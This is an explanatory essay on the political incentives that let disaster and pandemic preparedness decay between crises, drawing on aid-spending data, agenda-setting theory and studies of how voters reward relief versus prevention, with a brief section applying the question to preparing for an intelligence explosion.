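# Political incentives that erode preparedness between crises

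## What preparedness is and how it wears away

Governments tend to strengthen their defences against a disaster soon after one strikes, then let them weaken in the years before the next. Much of the evidence comes from epidemics, but the pattern also appears in natural disasters and civil defence. The quiet period is the time between two crises of the same kind, when the threat is out of sight.

Preparedness is everything people do before a disaster to reduce the harm it will cause, such as building a sea wall or holding an evacuation drill. Relief is the spending and help that come afterward, such as a field hospital or a rebuilding grant.

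Specialists often define preparedness more narrowly. *Preparedness* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), limits it to the knowledge and capacities that help people anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. That definition plainly covers the drill but arguably not the sea wall. *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, likewise separates prevention, which lowers the chance that a dangerous pathogen reaches people, from preparedness, which builds the ability to respond if it does. Some studies of disaster spending use "prevention" for both. The broad sense of preparedness works best for a question about political incentives, because the sea wall and the drill both cost money now and bring benefits later, if at all.

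Preparedness consists of people, stocks, plans, legal authority and money. The UNDRR entry is similar, listing contingency planning, stockpiles, training and field exercises, backed by institutional, legal and budgetary support. All of these deteriorate without upkeep. Trained staff retire or take other jobs, and their replacements may never have worked through an emergency. Vaccines and drugs expire. Plans go out of date when the ministries they describe reorganise, and their contact lists go out of date sooner. Emergency powers can lapse on a fixed date. Reserve funds lose value to inflation, and finance ministers short of cash spend them on other things. The parts also depend on one another, since ventilators are of little help without people who can run them.

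### A simple model of the decay

One can treat readiness as a stock that leaks, much as economists treat machinery that depreciates:

R(t+1) = (1 − d)R(t) + I

Here R(t) is readiness in year t, d is the share of it that decays in a year, and I is the amount the year's investment adds. Readiness holds steady at R = I/d, where investment replaces the loss.

Suppose that a fifth of readiness decays each year (d = 0.2) and that a government invests 20 units a year, which keeps readiness at 100. If the government then cuts investment to 5 units a year, readiness falls over the next five years to 85, 73, 63, 56 and about 50. If the lower budget continues, readiness gradually approaches 25. These numbers are illustrative, and the true rate of decay surely differs between a store of rubber gloves and a team of epidemiologists.

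Even so, the arithmetic shows a delay that matters for the politics. Investment drops by three quarters at once, but readiness drops by only 15% in the first year, so the minister who makes the cut gets the whole saving, while most of the loss in readiness comes under a successor.

The other is that neglect followed by a burst of rebuilding can cost less than steady upkeep, which is less comfortable for advocates of steady funding. To get from 50 back to 100 in a single year, the government would have to invest about 60 units, three times the normal amount. Over the six years it would still have spent only about 85 units, against 120 for steady upkeep. The saving depends on two conditions: no disaster arrives in the lean years, and money can buy readiness back within a year. The second often fails, because experienced staff take years to train. The first is a gamble that any single government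 usually wins. Sharma and colleagues report an estimate that the chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 is roughly 20% over the next decade. If that rate stayed constant, the average wait would be about 45 years. In the example above, readiness falls halfway to its new low level in about three years. On these numbers, the country would most likely have finished running down its defences long before the next such pandemic.

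The model represents readiness as a single number, which hides the weakest part, and that part may determine how a response goes. It also assumes a constant rate of decay, which is unlikely, since a skill people use every week fades more slowly than one they practise once a decade.

### Panic and neglect in the aid records

*From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, 2017) gave the pattern its usual name, "panic and neglect". Money arrives quickly when a serious outbreak occurs, and funding for preparedness lapses once news coverage fades. The group formed in 2016, after the West African Ebola epidemic, with support from the World Bank and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Its chair, Peter Sands, stressed in the preface that preparedness is an ongoing requirement, not a one-off purchase. In the model, I rises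 sharply after a disaster and then falls below the cost of upkeep.

Records of what donors paid are a reasonable way to check this claim about money, at least for poor countries. Almost 80% of the financing for pandemic preparedness, prevention and response in low-income countries comes from outside sources, according to *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026), a brief from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks official aid.

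A research team compared how much donors spent on "global functions" in 2013, 2015 and 2017, before, during and after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. Global functions are health work that benefits many countries at once, such as research on neglected diseases or the control of threats that cross borders. Members of the team summarise the results in a Brookings commentary, *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020). The team combined the project records that donors file with the OECD and a survey of spending on new products for neglected diseases. A keyword search picked out about 21,000 of some 84,000 health projects, which the researchers then sorted by hand according to their main purpose.

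| Year | Donor funding for global functions | Share of all donor health funding | Part for epidemic and pandemic preparedness and response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | $5.9 billion | 23% | about $0.2 billion |
| 2015 | $7.3 billion | 29% | about $1.0 billion |
| 2017 | $7.0 billion | 24% | about $0.5 billion |

The last column rises fivefold and then falls by half, which fits the phrase. But it combines preparedness with response, and most of the 2015 money went to fighting Ebola, spending that ought to fall when an epidemic ends. The 2017 figure is also more than double the 2013 one, so some of the increase lasted at least until then. The totals are better evidence of neglect. Between 2015 and 2017, donor funding for health as a whole grew by about $3.5 billion, while funding for global functions shrank. Figures from only three years cannot establish a cycle, however.

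A longer series comes from Micah, Bhangdia and colleagues (2023), in *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, who estimated aid for pandemic preparedness in every year from 1990 to 2021. They searched the databases of aid agencies for phrases such as "pandemic planning", "epidemic alert" and "outbreak response", used the agencies' accounts to avoid counting the same dollar twice, and adjusted everything to 2021 prices. The total was $52.6 million in 1990 and $477.4 million in 2019. It then jumped to $1,049.6 million in 2020 and fell to $786.6 million in 2021, though the figure for 2021 is a preliminary one that relies on budget data. The drop comes to a quarter of the 2020 level. (The paper gives 33.4%, which is the gap as a share of the lower figure.)

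Over three decades, preparedness aid mostly grew from a tiny base, with a spike at the end. This does not fit a reading of "panic and neglect" in which spending always returns to where it began. The stronger evidence of neglect is how low spending stayed. The same researchers, in an article for Think Global Health, put the total for 1990–2021 at $6.5 billion, less than 1% of health aid. In 2020 and 2021, donors gave $37.8 billion for the health response to COVID-19, about 21 times the $1.8 billion they gave for pandemic preparedness. An expert panel that reported to the G20 had asked donors for an additional $15 billion a year. Preparedness aid in 2021 was about a twentieth of that amount.

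These figures are imprecise. A keyword search misses projects whose descriptions lack the right words, and including "outbreak response" counts some relief spending as preparedness. Quirk and colleagues (2021) compared records of donor funding for Ebola and found totals from $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion, depending on the database. A gap that wide would be larger than most year-to-year changes in preparedness aid, so only the large changes are reasonably reliable.

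Health aid has fallen sharply since COVID-19, although the available totals cover more than preparedness. *Financing Global Health 2025*, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, estimates that health aid fell from $80.3 billion in 2021 to $39.1 billion in 2025. The end of the COVID-19 response explains only part of this fall, because the 2025 level was the lowest in more than 15 years. Fading memory of the pandemic may also have contributed, but IHME notes that leading donors justified their cuts by the need to spend more on defence. The OECD projects that the health aid its donor countries give directly will fall further in 2026, to 63% below its 2022 peak.

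Some cuts come even during an outbreak. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the German government proposed cutting its flexible fund for international public health by 15.3%, to €47.33 million, in a budget that raised total federal spending by 5.9%. The fund supports pandemic preparedness along with other work. The proposal came during the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record, so an outbreak abroad evidently does not guarantee a surge in funding. There is still some new money. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026.

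All of this measures investment, the I in the equation, which is not the same as readiness. The Think Global Health article describes research finding that traditional measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity, had no meaningful link to how countries fared in COVID-19, while trust in government did. This is a strong reason not to treat a budget as a measure of safety. The link between lost funding and harm is easier to see with malaria. Brookings cites 75 times, across 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s, that malaria came back after a period of control. In most of them, policymakers had withdrawn funding once the disease seemed beaten.

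### Why the question arises for AI

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of progress fit into years or less. Nobody knows when one might begin. Whatever preparations turn out to include, they would need skilled people, workable plans, legal powers and money, all of which decay. The decay hardly matters if the wait is short, but after ten years with no upkeep, at the illustrative rate of a fifth a year, only about a tenth of an early effort would remain. Pandemics have happened before, but an intelligence explosion never has, so governments have no earlier disaster of the same kind to frighten them into a first round of spending, and no record from which to estimate how long the quiet period will be.

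### The candidate causes

Readiness can fall because investment is too low or because decay is too fast. Several proposed causes lower investment. Public attention fades after a disaster, voters may reward relief more than preparedness, and officials may get no credit for harm that never occurs. People may also respond less to a warning after an earlier one seemed wrong or overdone, which is known as alarm fatigue. Legislatures often fund preparedness one year at a time, so they have a chance to cut it every year. Other proposed causes speed up decay. Governments close the offices they set up after the last crisis, and organisations lose their institutional memory, the practical knowledge held in their people, records and routines.

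## How public attention rises after a disaster and fades

The standard account of fading attention is more than fifty years old. The economist Anthony Downs, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), argued that American interest in domestic problems rises and falls in a regular sequence, which he called the issue-attention cycle. He thought the sequence had more to do with how the news media and the public interact than with whether the problem itself was getting better or worse. It has five stages:

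1. The problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are often at their worst at this point.
2. A dramatic event, such as the American riots of 1965–1967, brings sudden alarm. Optimism comes with it, because the public expects politicians to claim that they can solve the problem.
3. People slowly realise what a solution would cost, both in money and in sacrifices by large groups. Drivers discover, for instance, that their cars are part of the smog.
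4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually causing alarm.
5. The problem goes into a kind of limbo, with occasional revivals. It still gets more attention on average than it did before anyone had noticed it.

Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population, much more than they hurt everyone else. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they either are not exciting in themselves or stop being exciting once the dramatic pictures end.

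Disasters fit some of these conditions better than others. In a quiet period, hardly anyone is suffering and there is nothing to film. Whether anyone benefits from the danger depends on the hazard. Developers and homeowners gain from building on a flood plain, but apart from taxpayers in general, it is hard to name a group that gains from an empty vaccine store.

Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porecca proposed a more psychological account for epidemics in 2016, the fear-apathy cycle, which the health-policy scholar Ashley Fox (2020) later applied to COVID-19. It rests on two biases. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging an event likely when examples come easily to mind. Probability neglect is a failure to weigh the odds of the worst case, so that people treat it either as imminent or as not worth a thought. An epidemic frightens people, the memory fades, and investment in health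 staff and infrastructure fades with it. Fox adds that in early 2020 the examples that came to mind were SARS and MERS, two related coronaviruses that each killed roughly 800 people before health workers contained them. That was a comforting precedent, as long as one forgot how much work the containment had taken. (Alarm fatigue can add to the indifference.)

The fear-apathy account is plausible but hard to test, since the same two biases can explain both overreaction and neglect. It also has different implications for remedies than Downs's account. Reminders might help if people simply forget, but they probably won't if people lose interest, as Downs argues, because they have learned what a solution costs.

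### What opens a policy window

In *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that harms or could harm a particular community and becomes known to the public and policymakers almost simultaneously. Officials have little chance to keep the problem off the agenda because the public learns of it when they do.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) described three largely independent "streams": problems, proposals and politics. Specialists work on proposals for years whether or not anyone is listening. A policy window opens when a disaster makes a problem pressing or an election changes who is in charge, and somebody then has to attach a proposal to the problem. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They may be legislators, officials, researchers or lobbyists, but they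 need to have a proposal ready because developing one usually takes longer than the window lasts.

Public outrage over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock, as Birkland recounts in *After Disaster*. Not every disaster has this effect. The effects of focusing events vary over time and across policy areas, according to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland names some conditions that help: news coverage, a threat that matters to much of the public, existing advocacy groups, and ideas that predate the disaster.

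Kingdon held that policy windows close quickly, but he did not say how quickly. The 2005 lecture gives a rough idea by matching laws to the earthquakes that prompted them. California passed the Field Act, on the safety of school buildings, in the same year as the Long Beach earthquake of 1933. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, it passed laws on building near faults in 1972, on hospitals in 1973 and on a Seismic Safety Commission in 1975. Most of the other state laws on the list followed within three years of an earthquake. This is weak evidence, because the more time passes, the less likely anyone is to credit a law to a particular earthquake. Some windows matter mainly because they start work that produces results much later. The Alaska earthquake of 1964 prompted the first ideas for a national earthquake policy, but Congress did not pass the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction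 Act until 1977.

A proposal that is ready may still be a bad one. In the rush after a disaster, people push the causes they already had. Engineers, for example, call for spending on infrastructure. Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013) sorts official responses into five patterns. Governments may change policy without investigating, as the United States did with the Patriot Act after September 11. They may produce a superficial report, make changes that have little to do with what the investigators recommend, or investigate carefully and then do nothing. Birkland counts a response as learning only when a careful investigation leads to a fitting change, as when NASA began inspecting heat shields much more closely after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003.

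Public attention lasts only a short time after a disaster, and rushing to act within it has drawbacks. A country that wants to use that time well has to work out what to do between disasters, when few people outside the relevant professions are interested.

### Why earthquakes taught more than hurricanes

Birkland found that American earthquakes repeatedly led to new policy, but he could identify only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, with as much influence on state policy. Andrew exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes. Florida changed its codes, set up a catastrophe fund, and in 1999 started a programme that spends $10 million a year on reducing hurricane losses.

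Birkland gives several reasons. Nobody can forecast an earthquake, so people dread it more and have to rely on strong buildings, whereas a hurricane warning gives them time to leave. Large earthquakes have been concentrated in one place, while hurricanes hit scattered parts of a long coast. Engineers can do a lot to strengthen a building, but limiting hurricane damage often requires unpopular restrictions on where people build. A large profession also pushed for earthquake preparedness. Seismologists founded their society in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, and they and the structural engineers kept pressing until the country had a national programme. A similar programme for wind came only in 2004.

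When there had been no recent earthquake, witnesses who testified to Congress about earthquakes talked mostly about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Witnesses on hurricanes talked about relief whether or not a storm had just struck.

All these reasons point in the same direction, so a comparison of two hazards cannot tell us which of them did the work. I'd guess

 the profession mattered most in quiet periods, since it was the only one of these forces still at work when nothing was shaking. Birkland borrows the phrase "policy without publics" for natural hazards: no mass movement campaigns against earthquakes, so experts have to keep the issue alive.

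### How far attention falls

News coverage shows the same contrast, nearly stopping between hurricanes but continuing between earthquakes. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland sorted *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002 by whether they concerned a current event. Of 376 stories on hurricanes, only 13 were not about a current storm, or about one a year. Of 345 stories on earthquakes, 210 were not about a current earthquake, and many discussed the risk of a bigger one.

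Journalists also need conflict. *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who calls natural disasters a particularly good example of coverage that surges and then declines. He adds that the media struggle to build a compelling story around consensus. This makes preparedness harder to cover, because few people openly oppose it.

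The starting level of attention may be falling too. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) used Google searches to compare public interest over a year in 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before. The paper attributes the drop to information overload, misinformation and political polarisation, but with only six storms in each group, differences between the storms could explain some of it. Neither this comparison nor Birkland's count measures how quickly attention fades after a given disaster.

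*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) more directly tested Downs's claim that attention settles above its old level. It coded 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for this activity. Of the twelve areas that could be compared with opinion polls, seven peaked in the same decade as public concern and four peaked in the decade after. Where the data covered the periods before and after a peak, activity averaged 66% higher afterward than before.

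That supports Downs, though less strongly than the figure suggests. Abolishing an agency counts as activity, although the creation of new agencies also tended to be higher after the peak. Only a handful of areas had usable data on both sides. A decade is also a very coarse unit, since a preparedness budget can rise and fall sharply within one. Peters and Hogwood also warned that issues driven by outside crises, such as wars and energy shortages, may not follow Downs's cycle, and natural disasters seem more like those crises than like his examples of poverty and pollution.

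### When a disaster crowds out policy

Public attention can also fail to produce policy even at its peak. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models how this happens with climate disasters. The paper uses "mitigation" to mean cutting greenhouse gas emissions, whereas emergency managers use it to mean limiting disaster damage.

In the model, a government that wants to be re-elected chooses how much to spend on mitigation, m, and on reconstruction, r. Voters consume what is left of output:

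C = AK(1 − δD) − m − r

Here AK is normal output, D is 1 if a disaster has just struck and 0 otherwise, and δ is the share of output it destroys. The disaster also raises voters' estimate of the future hazard. If a rational forecast would rise by ψ, theirs rises by (1 + θ)ψ, where θ measures how much they overreact to fresh news. With θ = 0.5, their estimate rises 1.5 times as much as the evidence warrants.

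The government spends on mitigation until the benefit of the last unit equals its cost. A disaster can raise the benefit, because voters see more danger ahead. It certainly raises the cost, because output has fallen and roads and houses need repair, so spending on mitigation leaves less money for things people now need more. Mitigation falls when the cost rises by more than the benefit, after accounting for changes in reconstruction spending.

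Greater fear of a disaster does not necessarily make mitigation more valuable to voters. For voters who care only about expected losses, its value depends on how much it lowers the chance of disaster, not on how high that chance is. A cut of one percentage point is worth as much to a calm voter who sees the risk fall from 5% to 4% as to a frightened one who sees it fall from 20% to 19%. A voter who also dislikes uncertainty may value the cut less once disaster seems likely anyway.

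Severity has no simple effect either. Doubling the damage roughly doubles both the benefit and the cost of mitigation. Galanis and colleagues argue that the worst disasters are still especially likely to reduce mitigation, because the strain on resources compounds while the value of lowering the risk levels off, but they do not prove this for every case.

The squeeze can also outlast public alarm, because capital rebuilds more slowly than alarm fades. In an invented example, if the push from alarm started out twice as strong as the squeeze but halved every year, while the squeeze shrank by a tenth a year, mitigation would rise at first and then drop below its normal level after about 14 months. In the paper's calibrated example, mitigation falls immediately, reaches its lowest point about eight years after the disaster, and stays below normal for well over a decade.

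Galanis and colleagues use the eight major storms that hit Western Europe in quick succession in 1990 as an illustration. They looked for years in which a country's count of climate-related disasters exceeded its own average by four standard deviations. Apart from Spain in 2019, the only cases were Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in 1990. They compared these four with 12 other Western European countries. No country in either group had passed a mitigation law in the 1980s. The comparison group began passing them in 1990, but the four did not until 1997. Over 1990–2000, the four had on average 0.303 fewer laws each, a gap about as large as the average country's total. Meanwhile, concern about global warming tended to rise more between 1989 and 1991 in countries with heavier storm damage.

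The paper uses this comparison to motivate its model, not to test it, because 16 countries are too few for firm causal conclusions. Data on public concern were too limited for the same kind of comparison. The counts are also so small that one more law in 1990 in any of the four countries would have raised their average by 0.25 and closed most of the gap. The same storms also struck Britain and Germany, which are in the comparison group.

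The squeeze applies less clearly to preparedness. A stronger sea wall can be part of the reconstruction, so preparedness and repairs need not compete as emissions laws and repairs do. Giordono, Boudet and Gard-Murray (2020), whose work the paper reviews, compared 15 cases of extreme weather and found that local policy changes mostly concerned managing risk and adapting to it, with little on emissions. But *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (2021), also in that review, covered 85 countries and found that more frequent or more severe hazards were generally not associated with better policy for reducing disaster risk.

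### What stays when attention goes

Laws and agencies seem to last longer than public interest, but Downs overstated this when he wrote that institutions created at the peak of interest "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government had set up for its War on Poverty. Within three years of his writing, Congress had replaced the office with a successor agency, and in 1981 it abolished the successor. Some of the programmes, such as Head Start for young children, survived in other departments.

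A statute helps a programme survive. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) created Project Impact, which built local partnerships to reduce disaster damage. The Bush administration ended it in 2001, calling it ineffective, and supporters in Congress failed to restore its $25 million. Birkland thinks it was easy to end partly because it was an initiative of FEMA's director, James Lee Witt, rather than a requirement of Congress, and partly because few local champions fought for it. The earthquake programme, created by statute in 1977, was still running more than 25 years later.

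Congress can pass a law and then fail to fund it. It passed a flood insurance law in 1956, but the programme never started because the House refused to provide the money. A 1988 law did fund work to reduce future damage, by tying the money to federal repair aid after a disaster. Politicians are most willing to spend then, because relief is popular. Yet from 1988 to mid-1996 this spending was less than 2% of the amount spent on general disaster relief. In 2000 Congress added a fund that communities could use before a disaster, but the sums were small and later budget cuts weakened the programme.

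Senior officials' time is even easier to lose, because no law can require a minister to stay interested. FEMA's commitment to reducing damage owed much to Witt, who left with the Clinton administration. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that the agency was already in decline before September 11 and that the attacks then shifted attention from natural hazards to terrorism. FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, and Congress moved its preparedness work to a separate part of the department. Congress returned that work to FEMA in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina.

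## What voters reward: relief, prevention or neither

Governments might keep preparing after public attention fades if voters rewarded them for it at the next election. The best-known study of American elections found no such reward, but in more recent surveys most Americans say they would give one. This disagreement affects the choice of remedy. Publicising preparedness could help a good deal if voters care about it but never hear about it, and would be wasted effort if they don't care.

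### Disaster money and presidential votes

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in roughly 3,100 counties with those counties' results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They added up each county's relief and preparedness money over the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control projects, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

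From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion a year in damage to property and crops, in 2008 prices. The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1.

Places that often flood may differ politically from places that don't, so Healy and Malhotra used county and year fixed effects instead of simply comparing counties. The county effects account for whatever stays constant about a place, so the analysis compares each county with itself at other elections. The year effects account for whatever affected the whole country, such as the state of the economy. The regression also controls for disaster damage and for the incumbent party's previous vote in the county. Roughly, it tests whether the president's party did better than expected in a county that had received more money than usual.

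Voters did reward relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 a head gains the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in the county. Spending is measured as ln(dollars per head + 1), with a coefficient of 0.454, so the gain is 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77. A simpler version of the regression gives about 0.6 points. About 93% of the county records show less than $10 a head, so either gain takes an unusually large amount of relief.

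Healy and Malhotra also estimate the cost of winning a vote through relief spending. Raising relief by 1% costs about $122 million over four years and wins about 4,500 of 100 million votes, or about $27,000 per vote. The true cost is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that a 1% increase has its full effect everywhere, when there was no relief to increase in more than half of the county records.

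They found no detectable reward for preparedness. The estimate is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is also fairly precise, which makes it reasonable evidence that any reward was small. At the usual 95% level, the same increase from $1 to $10 a head could have gained the president's party at most about 0.12 points.

The relief result is somewhat less secure, because administrations choose where relief goes. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party in the previous election. If administrations also favour places where they are gaining ground, relief will appear to win more votes than it does, and controlling for the previous vote only partly corrects for this.

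Relief doesn't always win votes, either. After Hurricane Katrina the federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the Republicans still lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters judged the government by its bungled early response, which dominated the news, rather than by the money that came later.

### Where the $15 estimate comes from

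If preparedness did little good, voters would be right to ignore it. Healy and Malhotra therefore also estimated how much damage it prevents, by relating each county's disaster damage to its preparedness spending in the previous two election cycles. Their estimate that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 comes from the following steps:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending reduced damage in the current four-year cycle by 0.105%.
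2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the reduction is worth about $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase costs $6.7 million.
4. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar in one cycle.
5. The protection continues into later cycles, but those benefits count for less. Interest of 4% a year compounds to a factor of 1.17 over four years, and depreciation of 6% a year to a factor of 1.26. Each cycle's benefit is therefore worth 1/(1.17 × 1.26), or about 68%, of the one before.
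6. Adding up all future cycles gives 7.37/(1.17 × 1.26 − 1), or about $15.

In dollars, the series starts at about $5.00, then $3.40, then $2.30, and keeps shrinking.

The figure is often repeated, but it is imprecise. The standard error in step 1 alone implies a range of about $3 to $27. The 6% depreciation rate comes from research on physical capital in American manufacturing, so it may suit a levee but probably doesn't suit a trained team. If protection declined by a fifth each year, as in the earlier illustrative model of readiness, the total would fall to $4 or $5.

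The return also depends on the kind of preparedness the money buys. When Healy and Malhotra looked separately at spending meant to improve disaster response, such as training for emergency crews, they found no significant effect on damage. The $15 figure therefore applies more to sea walls than to drills. Drills can still be useful, because the damage figures cover only property and crops, and a good evacuation mostly saves lives.

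Finally, the $15 is an average return on the projects that the government funded. Suppose that a government builds three levees of equal cost, starting with the most exposed town, and that they save $30, $10 and $5 for each dollar spent. The average is $15, but a fourth levee, in a safer town, might save only $3. Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending an extra $1 per American, or about $291 million, would bring a net gain of $4.07 billion, but they acknowledge that this assumes new projects would do as well as the old ones. The estimate is good evidence that past spending was worthwhile and that somewhat more would have been too, but it can't reliably predict the effect of a tenfold increase.

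Other estimates are similar or lower. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, gives a range of $4 to $15. *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, a Georgia Tech news article, cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure of $13.

### Are voters myopic?

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations that the word "myopic" usually suggests, such as that voters remember only the last few months or care only about immediate benefits. Most of them failed. Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters were not simply responding to whatever was most recent. Larger preparedness projects did no better than small ones.

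About 45% of preparedness money went to projects that started and finished within one presidential term, and these won no votes either. This suggests that the lack of reward isn't simply due to projects taking so long that a later president gets the credit.

The most revealing test separates money paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for a farmer's lost crops, from money spent on collective goods, such as clearing debris or building flood defences. The table shows the effect of raising spending from $1 to $10 per person, calculated from the paper's coefficients, with 95% confidence intervals based on its standard errors.

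| Type of spending | Change in incumbent party's vote (percentage points) | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All relief | +0.77 | 0.33 to 1.22 |
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.89 | 0.46 to 1.32 |
| Collective relief | −0.09 | −0.62 to 0.45 |
| All preparedness | −0.23 | −0.58 to 0.12 |
| Preparedness finished within one term | −0.24 | −0.66 to 0.17 |
| Collective preparedness | −0.17 | −0.46 to 0.12 |
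| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.22 | −1.94 to 1.50 |

Only relief paid to individuals won votes. Clearing debris had no more detectable effect on votes than flood control did, even though it happens after a disaster, when everyone can see the need for it. The pattern therefore seems to reflect a preference for cheques over public works at least as much as a preference for relief over prevention. Preparedness is at a disadvantage because it consists almost entirely of public works.

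The data can't show whether voters reward preparedness spending that is paid directly to them, such as a grant to strengthen their own roof, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals. That small share is also why the last row of the table has such a wide range.

Healy and Malhotra kept the word "myopic" but narrowed it to mean that voters are unwilling to spend money on disasters before they happen. This is a claim about what voters want, and presidential election results are indirect evidence of that.

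### What people say they want

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, a paper for the *Journal of Politics*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. They use "prevention" broadly, to include preparedness. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

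Such answers can be shallow, since hardly anyone wants to speak against prevention. The researchers therefore tried to find out whether people had thought about prevention before the survey raised it. They first asked respondents to write down what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% brought up prevention while 33% brought up relief. They also gave people arguments on both sides. Hearing the case for one somewhat reduced support for the other, by a similar amount in each direction.

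The survey also included an experiment on voting. Respondents imagined a governor running for re-election who either had or had not increased spending on prevention, and then one who had or had not increased spending on relief. In each case the increase meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Respondents rated whether they would vote for the governor on a scale from 0 (definitely would not) to 1 (definitely would). Spending more on prevention raised the average rating from 0.44 to 0.57, while spending more on relief raised it only from 0.45 to 0.48. In the paper's regression, prevention spending raised the rating 3.3 times as much as relief spending did.

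This looks like the reverse of what happened in real elections, but the experiment leaves out two features of those elections that probably matter. Every respondent was told exactly what the governor had done, and none received any relief, although cheques to individuals were the only form of relief that won votes in the county data. The experiment is good evidence that people approve of a governor who spends on prevention when they know about it, but it provides little evidence of how that approval would compare with the gratitude of somebody whose house the government has just helped to rebuild.

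Gilens and colleagues then looked for real votes and found 12 state ballot measures on natural disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Eleven were referendums that state legislatures put to voters at a general election. Nine of those passed (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums from 1990 to 2016. The number is small, though, and one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Some of the measures are also borderline cases of prevention. One let Louisiana use its budget reserve to cover the state's costs in federally declared disasters, which sounds more like relief.

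The ballot results show that voters will often pay for prevention when asked directly. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved Proposition 1E, which provided about $4 billion for levees and other flood defences. It won a majority even in Los Angeles and Orange counties, although most of the money would be spent elsewhere. But its supporters had invoked Hurricane Katrina, which struck the year before, so the vote is weaker evidence of how people vote when no disaster is recent. Healy and Malhotra report that in New Orleans, 30% of residents named levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The change in the question explains part of that drop, but probably not all of it.

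Referendums have no candidates, so their results don't show that voters reward politicians for prevention. Georgia Tech's article nevertheless presents them as evidence that Americans vote for candidates who favour prevention.

The surveys are also limited by their use of a non-probability sample. A company recruited respondents to match the population on characteristics such as age, race and party, but not at random, so the usual margins of error don't strictly apply. The researchers dropped people who rushed or failed attention checks, which cut the 2021 sample from 3,723 to 2,932, and weighted the rest. People who join survey panels and read the questions carefully may be more far-sighted than average. This could inflate the 49-point lead for prevention, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

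The 2021 survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have raised support for prevention, but the share putting prevention first was only about five points lower in 2023.

### Wording and trade-offs

The wording of the question may explain more of prevention's lead. Gilens and colleagues defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which almost implies that the spending will work, although real preparedness can fail.

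In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) used more neutral wording and got a more even result. They asked an online sample of 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between "preparing for disasters" and "providing disaster relief". The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. The task also differed by letting people split the money, so wording can't be the only reason for the contrast.

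Bechtel and Mannino took the public's preference for a roughly even split between relief and preparedness spending as a sign of limited support for preparedness, while Gilens and colleagues took it as a sign of strong support. The second reading seems better for judging actual policy, because an even split would give preparedness a much larger share than it has received. By Bechtel and Mannino's own count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

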